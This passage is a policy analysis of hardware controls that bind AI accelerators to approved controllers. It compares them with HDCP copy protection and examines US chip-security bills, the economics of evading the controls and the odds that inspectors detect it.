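Vendors also doubt that such systems can be made secure enough to justify their cost. Rohlf (2024) compares hardware controls on AI chips to copy protection for films and music, and argues that bypassing the controls must cost an attacker about as much for each additional chip as for the first. He adds that vendors will struggle to patch a mechanism in an adversary's hands, and that controls give no protection if the adversary can buy equally powerful chips without them. Petrie and Aarne partly agree. They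 think state-backed attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they cannot say what that would cost per device. Their estimate that displacing older chips could take up to 7.9 years also supports Rohlf's last point.

O'Gara and colleagues give some commercial reasons for vendors to cooperate. Reliable controls could reduce the need for export bans and so enlarge the market, although they admit that governments might want an extremely high level of confidence before relaxing existing bans. Vendors could also use the controls to enforce their own terms, for instance against customers who assemble gaming GPUs into AI clusters. Owners may object to that second use. In the constructed example, a rival company's controller works only if the accelerator's vendor certifies it, so the vendor could use a security check to exclude competitors. A regulator could reduce this risk by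 making an independent body responsible for certification.

### What US legislation would require

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was preparing to add three chip bills to its annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support the day before. His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia had lobbied the previous year to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

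The three bills have different targets, according to Faisal:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set rules for keeping track of exported AI chips, through either location signals or checks on inventories.

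Only the Chip Security Act concerns mechanisms attached to the chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. Rehman points out that the Commerce Department could choose audits alone, without any location signal.

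Nothing in the passages she quotes or in the published descriptions of the three bills requires an accelerator to check its peers or controller, or to stop working if a check fails. The definition of a security mechanism seems broad enough to cover both functions. But the bill's stated purpose is to find out whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and a chip can still pass every check on its controller after a smuggler moves the whole server.

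The public argument about feasibility has likewise been about tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, it is evidence that NVIDIA can locate chips, which is easier than making chips refuse unapproved partners when their owner is trying to defeat the restriction.

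NVIDIA has since begun to require some monitoring itself. According to Faisal, it announced on 30 November that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. NVIDIA can impose this through its terms of sale, without waiting for Congress or a new generation of chips.

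## Where the comparison between video links and AI chips holds and where it fails

Someone who knows the history of HDCP might argue against binding AI accelerators as follows:

1. Owners have physical possession of the devices.
2. An owner can extract the secrets inside a device.
3. Secrets from a few devices defeat the protection on all of them.
4. Nobody can repair hardware that customers have already installed.
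5. Therefore binding will fail.

All four premises were true of HDCP 1. Accelerators differ from televisions in ways that affect each of them.

### Do owners have unsupervised possession?

A company that buys accelerators keeps them in its own building, much as a family keeps a television at home. But many people who use accelerators rent them from a cloud company and never touch them. If a rule targets these renters and the cloud company cooperates, the potential attacker doesn't have the hardware, so we can learn little about that case from HDCP's history.

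Even a distrusted owner of AI chips may have to accept supervision, which HDCP's licensor could hardly have imposed on every television owner. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compliance with an AI treaty between rival states, assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards watch the monitoring equipment while it is in use.

The draft doesn't rely on binding, however. It advises against trying to build accelerators that two rival states could both trust, because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. Instead, it proposes putting simple devices on the network cables to record fingerprints of the data. The inspecting state would later demand a random sample of the original data for an automated check inside the owner's facility.

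### Can owners extract the secrets?

Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from servers. Ansari says the likely methods depend on the attacker's resources. A company trying to avoid licence fees would mostly look for mistakes in firmware or in the code that checks licences. A well-funded group in a permissive country could buy equipment to infer a key from a chip's power use. A state could use a semiconductor laboratory to open chips and rewire their circuits.

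Phones provide the most favourable evidence. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, as highly reliable. Rohlf (2024) accepts that it has largely withstood attacks in recent years, but expects an adversary to spend far more on evading export controls than anyone spends on unlocking an iPhone. The Secure Enclave also helps deter theft, which most iPhone owners want, whereas a company gets no comparable benefit from a cap on its accelerators.

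*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. AI hardware is also awkward to enclose, because cooling and fast data connections have to pass through the enclosure.

An attacker may not need a secret at all. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, an early Microsoft study of file sharing by Biddle, England and colleagues, argues that tying a program to one computer is easier than protecting a film. A film player has to hide a key, while the program only has to resist alteration. An accelerator that checks its controller is more like the program, but the study also observes that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

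### Does one break work on every device?

Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is "break-once, break everywhere". HDCP 1 was an extreme case. Accelerators with independent private keys can still share other flaws. Rohlf contrasts a memory error in every chip's firmware, which one program could exploit on all of them, with a key that each chip derives from its own tiny physical differences. An attacker might need custom equipment to extract each of those keys.

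Game consoles are a useful precedent because their owners have long installed modchips, small circuits that get around a console's restrictions. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, trace modchips and other attacks to implementation errors and poor security architecture. They say recent research on circuit-board tampering rarely discusses these causes. This is encouraging to the extent that better engineering can prevent such errors, but console makers made them despite strong commercial reasons to avoid them.

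Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to open and edit thousands of chips one at a time. He sees a greater danger in a state inserting a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, because every chip in the production run would then contain it. Independent device keys would not protect against such a backdoor.

### Can the vendor repair installed hardware?

HDCP's licensor could not renew device keys because many devices, such as Blu-ray players, had no network connection to receive new ones (Copyright and Technology, *Assessing the HDCP Hack*, 2010). Cable TV companies whose smart cards were compromised had to mail customers new cards.

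Most accelerators are in data centres with network connections, and companies replace them sooner than families replace televisions. CNAS also suggests making owners install repairs by requiring a licence that the chip uses up as it computes, so that the owner would have to update the chip to keep it running. This should work only if the owner hasn't already disabled the licence check, so the vendor has to fix a flaw before the owner exploits it.

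A vendor also cannot repair a mechanism that a chip was built without. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing unprotected accelerators in growing numbers, and that each year of delay adds to the stock. Owners of those chips can connect them to each other and ignore binding.

Binding therefore fails when the owner can alter devices unobserved and refuse repairs, and either one break works on every device or altering a few devices is enough. The claim that it always fails is too strong.

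### One film and ten thousand accelerators

Biddle and colleagues note that small-scale copying of physical goods was usually uneconomic, and that police and courts could stop large-scale copying. Digital files removed both obstacles. They assume that some users, possibly experts, will defeat any protection on a popular film. Everyone else can then copy the result.

If an expert spends $2,000 capturing a film and a million people watch copies, the cost is a fifth of a cent per viewer. Nobody has to alter the other viewers' players, so in the cost formula D + c × N, the number of devices to break, N, is 1 however large the audience.

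An accelerator's computing power can't be copied as video can, so an owner who wants 10,000 unrestricted accelerators must remove the restriction from each one.

The method can be copied, though, if it takes the form of a program or an extracted key. The code that broke the encryption on DVDs spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law prohibited distributing it. The AI model that the accelerators produce can also be copied. Ansari notes that once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, nobody can recall them.

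Whether the comparison with film holds therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. A single evasion can defeat a rule meant to prevent anyone from ever building and releasing a certain kind of model, much as a single captured copy can defeat a film's copy protection. But if the rule is meant to limit how much computing power a company or country has, each evasion adds only the accelerators that the owner has managed to unlock.

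### What freeing 10,000 accelerators might cost

The following invented figures compare a per-device break with a class-wide one.

| | Per-device break | Class-wide break |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Not counted | $5 million |
| Work on each accelerator | $2,000 | $10 |
| Total for 10,000 accelerators | $20 million | $5.1 million |
| Total for the next owner, if the method is public | $20 million | $100,000 |

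The class-wide break is cheaper for anyone who needs more than about 2,500 accelerators. For a first attacker who needs 10,000, it cuts the cost by about three quarters. The next owner saves far more, and many smaller organisations could afford the attack at $100,000.

Ansari proposes that evasion should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, but at these figures it may not. If an accelerator costs $30,000, 10,000 of them cost $300 million, and breaking each device would add less than 7% to that. A company that expected to profit from breaking the rule would probably pay it.

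A state could pay much more. At $100,000 per accelerator, the bill for 10,000 would be $1 billion, over three times the price of the chips. A government that could not buy unrestricted chips at any price might still accept that. The real cost per device is unknown, so it is hard to judge how many states a particular design would deter.

The owner will also look for the cheapest component to attack. If one controller manages eight accelerators, the owner can alter 1,250 controllers instead of 10,000 accelerators, which would cost $2.5 million at $2,000 per controller.

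### The chance of discovery

Altering many devices also creates many opportunities to be caught. Suppose, again for illustration, that each altered accelerator has a 0.1% chance of discovery, independent of the others. The chance of at least one discovery among N accelerators is

1 − 0.999^N.

| Altered accelerators | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
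| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An owner who alters 10,000 accelerators would escape discovery about once in 22,000 attempts. A single discovery may be enough to expose the whole scheme, which is why *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* relies on random samples instead of checks on every computation. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. This assumes the owner wants to keep the cheating secret, but a state that has openly abandoned a treaty doesn't care whether inspectors notice.

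The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If an owner alters all 10,000 accelerators in the same way and keeps them in one building, inspectors may find either all of them or none. The chance of any discovery would then be 0.1% instead of 99.995%, even though the average number discovered is ten in both cases.

A smuggling case that CNAS describes shows how one deception can cover many chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. He then shipped the chips to China.

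Attackers can also practise in secret on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that work reliably, as the treaty draft acknowledges. This lowers the chance of discovery for every device at once. According to the draft, attackers would still find this difficult because they would have to get through several layers of protection at every attempt.

False alarms make a real detection less useful. Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators, 10,000 of them altered, and inspectors detect ten of the altered ones. If an ordinary fault causes the same symptom in one of every 1,000 unaltered accelerators, the inspectors also get 90 false alarms. The owner can plausibly blame faults for all 100 alarms. The draft therefore recommends measuring the false alarm rate before deployment and agreeing in advance how to investigate each alarm.

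The result also depends on the owner needing many altered devices. If 20 were enough to link supposedly separate clusters, a possibility O'Gara and colleagues raise, the owner would pay $40,000 at the per-device price and face a 2% chance of discovery. The main advantage of accelerators over films would then almost disappear.

### Buyers and inspectors

HDCP protected films from millions of anonymous customers, any of whom might have the skill and curiosity to attack it. The most advanced AI developers are few and easier to identify. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips produced in 2023. A regulator could register and inspect such chips without interfering with most other electronics.

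Expensive security is also easier to sell in small markets. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* notes that military buyers accept extra costs that makers of consumer devices may be unable to pass on. But CSIS is sceptical about applying the idea of a "trusted chip" to export controls. Trusted supply chains are meant to protect a buyer from bad chips, whereas export controls are meant to keep good chips from an adversary.

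Having few buyers also has a disadvantage. A company or state could afford to employ specialists to look for a way around binding and, unlike the hackers who published HDCP's master key, would have a strong reason to keep any method it found secret.

Inspectors can visit large data centres, whereas they could not realistically have visited every home with a television. They still need to know where the accelerators are. A reader commenting on the treaty draft objects that a government and its companies could build data centres without the other side knowing. The draft's author agrees that this is a serious problem and leaves it to other measures.

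### What manufacturers gain from enforcing a rule

HDCP depended on several hundred licensees to protect their keys, whereas accelerators come from far fewer designers. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that only a small number of allied countries would have to coordinate to get governance mechanisms into all the most advanced AI chips. But with so few designers, one designer's mistake affects a large share of the world's accelerators. The concentration also may not last. Ansari points out that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

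Manufacturers need a reason to enforce a restriction that their customers dislike. Biddle and colleagues considered players that would look for a hidden mark in a film and refuse to play unlicensed copies. Because a player with this detector is strictly less useful than one without it, Biddle and colleagues expected few manufacturers to include the detector unless the law required it. The same applies to an accelerator that refuses to work with some controllers, if a rival sells one that works with all of them.

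HDCP gave manufacturers a commercial reason to comply, because their customers wanted to watch protected films. But Princeton CITP expected that after the master key became public, some manufacturers might bend the rules a little more to make their products work for customers. For AI chip makers, the incentive to comply could be access to export markets. CNAS recommends that the US government promise chip companies this access in return for specific security features.

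Manufacturers do sometimes restrict hardware for their own benefit. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security textbook, traces how technology for controlling game cartridges developed into cryptographic checks on accessories, which now support business models in dozens of industries. These checks resemble binding, since the main device accepts only parts that pass them. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement in favour of research on such mechanisms, gives the example of NVIDIA, which limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency so that more cards would be available for gaming.

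These precedents show that such restrictions are commercially practical. They are weaker evidence that the restrictions are secure, because a company can profit from a restriction that most customers obey even if some get around it. Such a restriction may not satisfy a regulator worried about one determined owner.

### Laws and borders

Boing Boing's *Intel threatens lawsuits against HDCP jailbreakers* (2010) reported that Intel had threatened to sue makers of circumvention devices. The threat carried less weight in some countries. Dark Reading thought Americans probably couldn't buy such devices legally, but noted that countries such as China enforced intellectual-property law less vigorously.

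Courts may be more effective against the owner of a large AI cluster than against people who copy films. Biddle and colleagues observed that companies generally removed pirate servers that employees had set up, partly because the companies feared lawsuits and because their managers could order the removal. A cloud company with offices, contracts and a bank account in the regulator's country has similar reasons to obey.

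A foreign owner has much less to fear if its own government wants the rule broken. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist mechanisms that give chip-producing countries, above all the United States, control over their computing. Courts in the importing countries are unlikely to help enforce such control. Binding is most attractive to regulators where their laws don't reach, but there it has to withstand attack with little help from courts or inspectors.

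### How many failures a rule can tolerate

HDCP's failure did limited harm, partly because people who wanted to copy films had easier ways to do it. For AI chips, the harm depends on how many accelerators escape the rule and who has them. CSIS suggests that an export-control agency might be satisfied with 95% compliance, while military systems could require more. With two million restricted accelerators, 95% compliance would leave 100,000 outside the rule. These might matter little if they were scattered among thousands of owners, but if one owner had them all, they would make a cluster about as large as those that O'Gara and colleagues describe leading developers using.

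The tolerable number may also fall over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how, after a leading developer demonstrates a new AI capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge reduce the cost of reproducing it, so more actors find it worth acquiring. If those actors also need fewer accelerators, a level of evasion that was harmless when the rule began could later be enough to build the model the rule was meant to prevent.
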